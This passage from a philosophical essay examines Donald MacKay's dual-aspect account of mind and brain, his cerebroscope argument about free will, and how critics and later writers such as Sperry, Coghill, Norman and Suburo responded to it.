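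MacKay had a better reason for distinguishing his view from Place's. If several patterns of firing can accompany the same experience, no single kind of brain process *is* seeing a sheet of paper. He also doubted that the physical correlate of experience is always confined to the head. A blind man with a cane perceives the world at the tip of the cane, and MacKay thought that the physical system embodying such an experience might extend "far beyond the boundaries of my skin". If so, experience is not just a brain process. But this is hard to reconcile with his story of the brain on the table, in which the right activity in the isolated tissue was enough for the experience.

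### One event, two aspects

MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, described two mathematicians arguing about a figure drawn on a blackboard. A passer-by cannot see why they are excited, because he thinks there is nothing there but chalk. MacKay called this way of thinking "nothing-buttery". The passer-by sees all the chalk but does not see it as geometry. It would be silly to ask whether the chalk causes the figure or the figure causes the chalk, because causes and effects are separate events, and here "we have not two events or situations, but one". MacKay thought that a person's mental and bodily activity form a unity of the same general kind, and called them "dual aspects of a unity".

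This is an identity claim about particular events. If only one event occurs when you decide something, your decision and its correlate in the brain are the same event. Philosophers call this *token identity*, to distinguish it from the claim that each kind of experience is a kind of brain process. Donald Davidson defended a version of it in 1971, arguing that every mental event is a physical event even though no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions.

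Norman resists the word "identity" and describes the relation as "constant conjunction". This does not fit the blackboard example, because a conjunction requires two things and the example has only one.

MacKay's position belongs to the family of dual-aspect theories, which hold that the mental and the physical are two sides of one reality. Spinoza, the best-known dual-aspect theorist, put the two sides on a par. MacKay did not, because he thought that experience depends on its embodiment as a message spelled out in lamps depends on the lamps. It is less clear whether he thought the aspects belong to the event itself or only to our ways of describing it. Smart could have accepted two ways of describing a brain process without giving up his identity theory. But MacKay treated the I-story as a record of facts, and he thought that no brain science could explain why those facts go with this particular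 piece of tissue. That only makes sense if the aspects are real features of the event. His account is therefore probably best called a dual-aspect theory of events, though Bunge could still ask what exactly an aspect is.

### Force on force, form on form

If a decision is not a separate thing, it cannot act on nerve cells from outside. MacKay explained how it can still determine an action by distinguishing two senses of "cause", an idea he traced to Aristotle. Physical explanations trace the exchange of energy and "the dependence of force on force". Informational explanations trace the exchange of information and control, and how form depends on form. For example, a calculator solving an equation shows the number 3 both because certain transistors have switched and because 3 is a root of the equation.

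Coghill reports that MacKay also used the example of an electric doorbell. If the battery is indoors beside the bell, the energy for the ringing comes from the battery, not from the visitor's finger. But the information that someone is at the door travels from the switch to the bell. So someone tracing the power would start at the bell, while someone asking why it rang would start at the switch. The example separates control from energy, but not from physical causes altogether, since the visitor still has to press the switch. That was enough for MacKay, because he thought that every informational cause has a physical embodiment.

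The distinction also helped him answer an objection to mechanistic theories of the brain. Critics said that if everything in the brain is nerve impulses, conscious and unconscious states must look alike to a physiologist. MacKay compared this to claiming that a telegraph engineer cannot tell one message from another because they are all electric current. An engineer who knows the code can use the current to check what the message was. A surgeon can make a conscious patient's hand move by stimulating the brain, and the patient will say "I didn't—it moved itself". On MacKay's view, this movement should differ from an ordinary action in how information flows through the brain, and no additional force is needed to explain the difference.

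MacKay applied this thinking to an experiment by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. People moved a hand whenever they felt like it and noted when they first became aware of intending to. Scalp electrodes detected brain activity building up about half a second before the movement, but people reported becoming aware of their intention only about 0.15 seconds before it. The brain seemed to have started the action before the person chose it.

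In his 1985 reply, MacKay compared a person to an aircraft's autopilot. The autopilot controls the plane's height and speed through a network of internal processes, but it does not control those processes in the same way, because "it is in them that it has its own being". Likewise, you control your hand, but not the brain activity in which you do the controlling. Finding that you did not order this activity in advance does not show that something else is in charge.

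This is a good answer to anyone who pictures the self as a commander whose troops have moved without orders, but it does not deal with the timing. Some lower system in the brain might settle the choice and signal the supervisory system too late for it to affect the action. Later research is more helpful to MacKay here. Macmillan Learning's *If Consciousness Arrives Late to the Decision-Making Party* describes work by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, who report that brain activity rises and falls continuously whether or not anyone is about to act. They place the decision at the point when this activity crosses a threshold, which is also about when people become aware of their intention. If they are right, the early build-up is not yet a decision.

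### Does the mind act down on the brain?

Roger Sperry, whose split-brain patients MacKay had tested, took a position between dualism and materialism that differed from MacKay's. In *Mind-Brain Interaction*, Sperry (1980) agreed that no mind exists apart from a working brain, but he argued that a complete account of the brain must include mental properties. He held that once nerve cells have generated thoughts, the thoughts follow laws of their own and control how the cells fire, just as a wheel rolling downhill carries its atoms along, whatever each atom might otherwise do. Sperry also pointed out that someone who understands all the electronics of a television still cannot explain why Mary struck John on channel 4, even though the programme determines, from moment to moment, how electrons flow to the screen.

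Sperry added that MacKay had misread Popper and Eccles, who in Sperry's opinion rarely meant that the mind disturbs the physiology. MacKay's reading seems better. Eccles wrote that the mind acts on neural centres and modifies their activity, and Sperry himself says that Eccles believed in a self that survives the death of the brain.

MacKay replied the same year. He denied that he made the mind impotent, and proposed using "cause" and "interaction" only for links within a single level, whether mental or physical. He suggested "necessity" for the link between levels. In 1960 he had described a man whose hallucinations might stop if a surgeon removed a brain tumour. Any doctor would say that the tumour was causing the hallucinations. Under MacKay's rule, the tumour causes the brain activity that embodies them. This wording is clumsier, but the surgeon has the same reason to operate.

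Sperry's wheel fits MacKay's account better than it fits Sperry's. The wheel's atoms go round because their neighbours push and pull on them, and its roundness is the way they are arranged, which adds no force. If, as Sperry insisted, mental forces do not "violate, disturb or intervene in neuronal activity", then the cells do just what physiology would lead us to expect, and it is hard to see what a complete physiological account would be missing. The alternative is that brains obey some extra law that applies only to the whole. Sperry conceded that his ideas were still beyond direct experimental test.

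### What is left for the I-story to cause?

MacKay's position faces the problem of causal exclusion, which philosophers associate with Jaegwon Kim. Suppose a woman decides to press a button and her finger moves. If the brain-story is causally complete, some event in her brain was enough to move the finger. If her decision was something other than that event, either the movement had two sufficient causes or the decision did nothing. It is hard to believe that every human action has two sufficient causes, so the decision seems to have done nothing. Eccles could avoid the problem by denying that the brain-story is complete, and Smart by saying that the decision is the brain event.

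Norman thinks that MacKay's ban on causal talk between levels makes such debates less pressing. But Kim's problem is about whether the decision moves the *finger*, and we can ask that without supposing that it moves the brain. Norman also argues that MacKay does not make the mind a by-product of the brain with no effects of its own, because for something to be true at the mental level, something else must be true at the physical level. People who think the mind is such a by-product can accept this dependence, since a dancer's shadow also cannot change unless something else changes, yet it does not move the dancer.

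MacKay's best answer is the one from the blackboard example, that there is one event and not two. The decision then has all the effects of the brain activity, because it *is* that activity under another description. This removes the surplus cause but commits MacKay to agreeing with Smart about particular events. We can still ask which features of the event produced its effects. If a skier shouts "Avalanche!" and the noise brings down the snow, the shout caused the avalanche, but the meaning of the word played no part in causing it.

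The skier's shout brought down the snow by its force, so shouting something else just as loudly would have had the same effect. The form of the woman's decision did matter, because if she had decided not to press the button, her finger would have stayed where it was. If a few of her brain cells had fired differently while her decision stayed the same, the finger would still have moved, since several neural states can embody one decision. The decision is therefore a better guide to what made the difference than the exact pattern of firing, and arguing with her would be a good way to stop her. So the I-story helps explain the movement even if the brain-story has no gaps.

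This answer works for deciding and preferring, as far as they consist in weighing options and choosing between them, but not for feelings. MacKay did not think a machine with the right evaluative structure must be conscious, so by his own account form might depend on form in the right way without anybody feeling anything. When a sore back makes you put down a heavy box, an engineer could explain your behaviour by signals and priorities without mentioning pain. MacKay would insist that it did hurt, but he had no way of showing that the pain, as distinct from the signals and priorities, helped make you put down the box.

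## How have others used the account, and what do they find wrong with it?

MacKay himself used the account mainly in the debate over free will. He argued for almost forty years that even if physics determines everything your brain does, it doesn't follow that your choice is already settled before you make it. It seems to follow because a scientist who knew your brain's exact state could then, in principle, calculate what you will do next, even if nobody told you the result.

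### The one person who need not believe it

MacKay imagined a "cerebroscope", an instrument that shows the complete state of a brain. A scientist uses it to predict that you are about to choose tea, and anyone else who hears the prediction would be right to believe it. But beliefs have correlates in the brain, so if you came to believe it, your brain would no longer be in the state from which the scientist calculated. She might look instead for a description that would become accurate once you believed it. Even if she found one, it would describe a brain that believes it, so it would be inaccurate if you didn't, and you would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that no complete specification of your immediate future exists that "you would be unconditionally correct to accept, and in error to reject" (*The Clockwork Image*, 1974, quoted by Helm in *The Contribution of Donald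 Mackay*). He called this the *logical indeterminacy* of a free choice, and thought it left people responsible for what they do.

The argument does not depend on people being contrary. Helm points out that Smith might well do what the scientist predicted, but once he has heard the prediction it is up to him. Norman also lists as a misunderstanding the idea that MacKay simply equated freedom with unpredictability, since other people can predict Smith perfectly well. Coghill compares the subject's position to the howl that builds up when a microphone stands in front of its own loudspeaker. MacKay extended the point to conversation. If two scientists train cerebroscopes on each other as they talk, neither can get a complete picture, because their brains are reacting to each other, though a third person who stays out of the conversation could.

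Coghill objects that the argument commits a *modal fallacy* by putting necessity in the wrong place. It is necessarily true that if Anna is a widow, she has been married, but this does not mean that Anna had to marry. Similarly, the scientist's result is a conditional: if the brain is in state B, the person will do A. If anything is inevitable, it is this whole conditional, and everyone should accept it, including the person whose brain it is. Coghill thinks the philosopher William Hasker, who debated the argument with MacKay in 1978, came close to spotting the flaw.

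MacKay could accept the conditional and still say that you can't use it to forecast your own action, because you can't consistently add that your brain is in state B. So the objection doesn't refute his narrower claim, but it is stronger against his inference from that claim to freedom. If your brain was in state B and nobody told you anything, you were going to do A, even though a message would have invalidated the calculation.

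Coghill's repair uses possible worlds, the complete ways things might have been. Your future is determined in a world where nobody tells you the prediction, but it stays open for you in a world where someone does. So even if determinism holds, the prediction is not a necessary truth, because it is not true in every possible world.

Coghill's version avoids the fallacy but yields very little freedom. It shows only that our actions are not necessary truths, which is also true of yesterday's rain. Nobody ever shows us complete predictions from our brain states, so on this version our actions are determined in the world we live in. A toy robot could also be built to turn left whenever told that it will turn right, and we would not hold it responsible for turning. MacKay would rightly reply that the robot believes nothing, but then responsibility depends on being able to believe and be reasoned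 with, and the I-story supplies that without the cerebroscope.

### What later writers took and changed

Coghill wrote in 2023 that "very little has been done to take his ideas forward" since MacKay's death, and he saw no obvious reason why. Those who used the account were mostly psychologists, brain scientists and Christians writing about science, and they usually changed it.

The psychologist Malcolm Jeeves was one of the first to use MacKay's account. Haas's *Complementarity and Christian Thought* (1983) names Jeeves's *The Scientific Enterprise and Christian Faith* (1969) as one of two books that introduced American readers to MacKay's ideas. Rios's *Claiming Complementarity* quotes Jeeves as saying that before we debate religious and scientific statements as rivals, we must establish that they are not complementary. MacKay had asked people to justify claims of complementarity as well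 as claims of conflict. Jeeves's rule requires only those who see a conflict to justify their claim, which makes complementarity much easier to claim.

According to Haas, the anatomist D. Gareth Jones followed MacKay in using complementarity to discuss responsibility and the brain. But Jones opens *The Relationship Between the Brain and the Mind* (1981) by asking about the "interaction" between thoughts, feelings and the brain, although MacKay had spent years trying to get people to stop using that word.

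In 1986, Thomas Ludwig and MacKay published a study of electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Ludwig took the title of his 1997 article in *Philosophical Psychology*, "Selves and Brains", from MacKay's reply to Bunge. In that reply, MacKay had presented his own position as a third option between interactionism and materialism, and the subtitle of Ludwig's article also described a path between the two.

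Norman turned MacKay's position into something like a school of thought, whose "Comprehensive Realist" replies to philosophers MacKay never read. He also applied the idea of standpoints to time, suggesting that a person's own time could run straight from death to resurrection while thousands of years pass for everyone else. MacKay had hoped for re-embodiment, but his favourite motto was "When short of data, keep mind open and mouth shut". Norman quotes the motto but says there comes a time when silence is no longer appropriate.

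The most practical use is by an Argentine researcher. Suburo (2017), in *The Brain and the Self in the Comprehensive Realism*, applied the two stories to recordings of the brain's electrical field. The field keeps roughly the same pattern over the scalp for about 80 to 120 milliseconds and then changes abruptly to another. Researchers call these brief stable periods microstates. Their patterns differ between abstract thought and visual imagery, and some researchers have called them "atoms of thought". That hypothesis has three parts:

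- The networks active during a microstate represent states of the conscious mind.
- Each microstate goes with a different class of mental activity.
- Microstates make up the conscious state.

Suburo accepts the first two and rejects the third, because she thinks it belongs to the I-story. MacKay would probably agree with her verdict, but her reason is doubtful, since the first part also mentions the conscious mind. It would be better to say that a microstate can accompany an experience without being part of it. Even as correlates, microstates are very coarse, since "visual imagery" covers much more than seeing a sheet of paper.

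Suburo also uses the account to argue that people with dementia still have a self. One patient, asked about a broken tooth, said that his daughter had braked too hard while driving him. The story seemed made up, but Suburo treats it as part of his I-story. She thinks that patients who have lost much of their language can still convey an I-story through gestures and other body language, if the people around them are willing to look for it.

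This is humane advice, but it changes what an I-story is. MacKay's list contained facts that a person would be lying to deny. "I remember my daughter braking" could go on the list if that is how it seems to the patient, even if the car never braked. The patient's gestures, however, are evidence that other people use to work out what he is experiencing. Suburo's version is more useful to a nurse, but it lacks the certainty that made the I-story MacKay's starting point.

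She makes another change that is harder to defend. She says the two stories describe "different aspects, but not two different levels", whereas MacKay thought the personal story was at a higher level. She also writes that the same brain state "could originate in different experiences". If she means that one brain state could accompany different experiences, she contradicts her statement a few lines later that experience never changes without a change in the brain.

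### Is this just supervenience?

Coghill sees a similarity between MacKay's view and supervenience, which he defines in the words of the philosopher Terence Horgan. Properties of type A supervene on properties of type B if and only if two objects cannot differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. If A is what people experience and B is the state of their brains, supervenience is very close to MacKay's working assumption. Coghill finds it curious that nobody mentioned the similarity in the questions after the Gifford Lectures, even though Davidson had already written about supervenience. He thinks the relation between the two ideas still deserves a proper study.

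MacKay's hierarchic complementarity is a stronger relation than supervenience as Horgan defines it, in at least one way. MacKay held that the dependence runs in one direction, so that a few bulbs in a sign can fail without changing its message. Horgan's definition allows this but does not require it. For example, the area of a square supervenes on the length of its sides and vice versa, but neither is at a higher level than the other.

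Norman thinks MacKay's account doesn't need the newer concept of supervenience. He mainly criticizes the philosopher Nancey Murphy, who calls her view "non-reductive physicalism". In *Physicalism Without Reductionism*, Murphy asks how such a view can avoid being reductive if mental events are neurological events that obey natural laws, and she looks for the answer in supervenience. As Norman explains it, she uses the concept to defend *downward causation*, in which the higher level selects which lower-level processes become active. He replies that if the mental and neural descriptions are of the same event, this amounts to saying that the event caused itself. He also complains that supervenience is as difficult as the mind-body problem it is meant to help with, and cites an introduction to it that is almost 400 pages long. He thinks MacKay avoids reductive materialism more simply, by keeping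 the two levels of description separate and not letting either act on the other.

Murphy had asked how reason can affect the brain. Norman answers for MacKay that reason doesn't need to act on the brain, just as the words in a sentence don't need to act on the ink. But ink ends up in the right order because a writer understood the sentence first. When a student follows a proof and accepts its conclusion, her nerve cells have to change in a way that fits the proof, and there is no writer in her head arranging them. MacKay's idea that form can depend on form gives a better answer. Years of learning have organised her brain so that the structure of an argument affects which cells fire, without a higher level acting on them. So Norman is probably right that MacKay doesn't need downward causation, although the comparison with ink doesn't show it.

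Supervenience means that experience and brain activity vary together, but it doesn't explain why. Someone who believed that God kept a separate mind and brain perfectly in step could accept it. MacKay goes further. On his view, the two vary together because they are one event, in which brain activity embodies experience as a sign's lamps embody its message. But someone who knows the code can work out the message from the lamps, while nobody could work out what a headache feels like from a pattern of firing alone. MacKay called this link a mystery, so he left embodiment unexplained.

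Norman discusses two philosophers who have tried to say more. One of them, Hasker, argued in 1995 that a person's awareness of their whole visual field is a single thing, and that no facts about the parts of the brain and their relations imply it. He concluded that the brain generates a mind distinct from itself, much as a magnet generates a magnetic field. Norman finds this strikingly close to MacKay's view, and wonders why Hasker resists learning about the mind from the brain when physicists have learned so much about magnetic fields from magnets. That is a good question about method, but neither it nor MacKay's self-supervising system explains why the activity of many cells should go with one unified experience.

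Lynne Rudder Baker proposed that a body *constitutes* a person, as a piece of marble constitutes a statue. She described constitution as "a relation more intimate than separate existence, but still not identity". Norman sees this as a more detailed version of what MacKay had in mind, and illustrates it with an answering machine that holds ten messages. You can copy the messages and smash the machine, or erase the messages and keep the machine. Each can therefore exist without the other, even though nobody would look for the messages somewhere outside the machine.

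The example shows why we should not simply identify a message with a machine. But only a copy survives the smashing, and the original recording is gone. It is far from obvious that a person could survive in the same way, and Baker did not think that duplicating someone's memories is enough. She held that a person survives only if the same first-person perspective does, but she admitted that she could not explain further what makes it the same, which seems to leave her with a version of MacKay's mystery.

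### Complementarity between whole disciplines

MacKay applied complementarity to science and religion as well as to mind and brain. Most of his critics wrote about religion, but some of their objections matter just as much for his account of mind and brain.

Haas, a chemist, preferred MacKay's version of complementarity to Bohr's but doubted that it helps anyone find the truth. He imagined a drunk driver who hits another car, apparently killing its driver. Eyewitnesses, a breath test and the skid marks all point to manslaughter, but the coroner testifies that the victim died of a heart attack moments before the crash. Haas regards all this evidence as complementary, but only the coroner's testimony settles the case.

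As Haas suspected some readers would say, this is a poor example of MacKay's idea, because each witness supplies only part of one physical story. But doctors do face the problem Haas meant to illustrate. Suppose a man becomes tired and withdrawn soon after his wife dies, and a blood test shows an underactive thyroid gland. His mood has both an I-story and a brain-story. The doctor can't decide from this alone whether to treat the thyroid, the grief or both, because that depends on what caused the mood. MacKay's account keeps her from assuming that one story excludes the other, but she needs ordinary evidence to find the cause.

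Haas also reports a 1976 exchange between MacKay and J. A. Cramer, who thought the electric sign example was circular. Cramer said that a materialist does not agree that the message needs a different kind of explanation from the circuits, and thinks it just needs a more complicated mechanical one. MacKay replied that he was offering a counterexample, not arguing by analogy. He meant to counter the inference that if one account is complete, there is nothing else to be said. Cramer added that, by Occam's razor, if one complete explanation is available, we should drop any more complicated one. MacKay answered that we need a second level when we find "something (or someone) to be reckoned with" at that level.

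Both men have a point. The sign can't prove that minds are more than mechanisms, because a materialist could describe the readers and their code in physical terms too. But MacKay only needed it to show that an inference was bad. His reply about Occam's razor is much more persuasive for minds than for religion, since everyone has an I-story but people disagree about whether there is a God.

Another complaint is that complementarity keeps its two sides too far apart. According to Rios, the theologian Sarah Coakley said in 2009 that it treats science and religion as separate categories that do not affect each other, and leaves room for a fully reductionist view. The review *An I Behind the Eye* notes that many critics called MacKay's own position a kind of "dualism", and says that any fair criticism must deal with the "unresolved nexus" between the two stories. It also points to evidence from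 MacKay's own field, where strict behaviourists had refused to accept people's visual experience as scientific data. MacKay thought this had held back discoveries about how the brain works. If so, brain scientists cannot write the brain-story without the I-story, because they need people's reports to know what many of the signals are for.

Ian Barbour, a writer on science and religion, wanted to restrict the term "complementarity" much more than MacKay did. Reich (1990), in *The Relation Between Science and Theology*, quotes his rule that complementary models must describe the same thing and be "of the same logical type". Barbour took part of this from Alexander, MacKay's old opponent. He concluded that complementarity belongs within a discipline and not between disciplines. Applied to mind and brain, his rule would exclude MacKay's main example, because "I feel sorry for Joe" and a description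 of firing cells are of different logical types. Barbour's restriction guards against loose comparisons, but it also excludes the cases for which MacKay wanted the concept.

Reich thought Barbour was too cautious. He gave mind and body as an example of complementarity, though he admitted that it was unclear which psychological model went with which physiological processes. He also wanted to relax MacKay's requirement that complementary descriptions cover the same situation, arguing that it is often easier to begin with different situations, each of which brings out one side. This is sensible advice for research, as long as the researcher eventually gets both descriptions of the same event, since otherwise she has no reason to think that her findings are connected.

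Reich's own example is the placebo effect, in which patients feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. He called it a manifestation of the link between mind and body, and did not expect anyone to understand it soon. For MacKay it would be no more mysterious than any other case of thinking. The patient's expectation is embodied in brain activity, which can affect the activity that embodies the pain. Physiologists can study how one affects the other without having to find a place where the mind acts on the brain.
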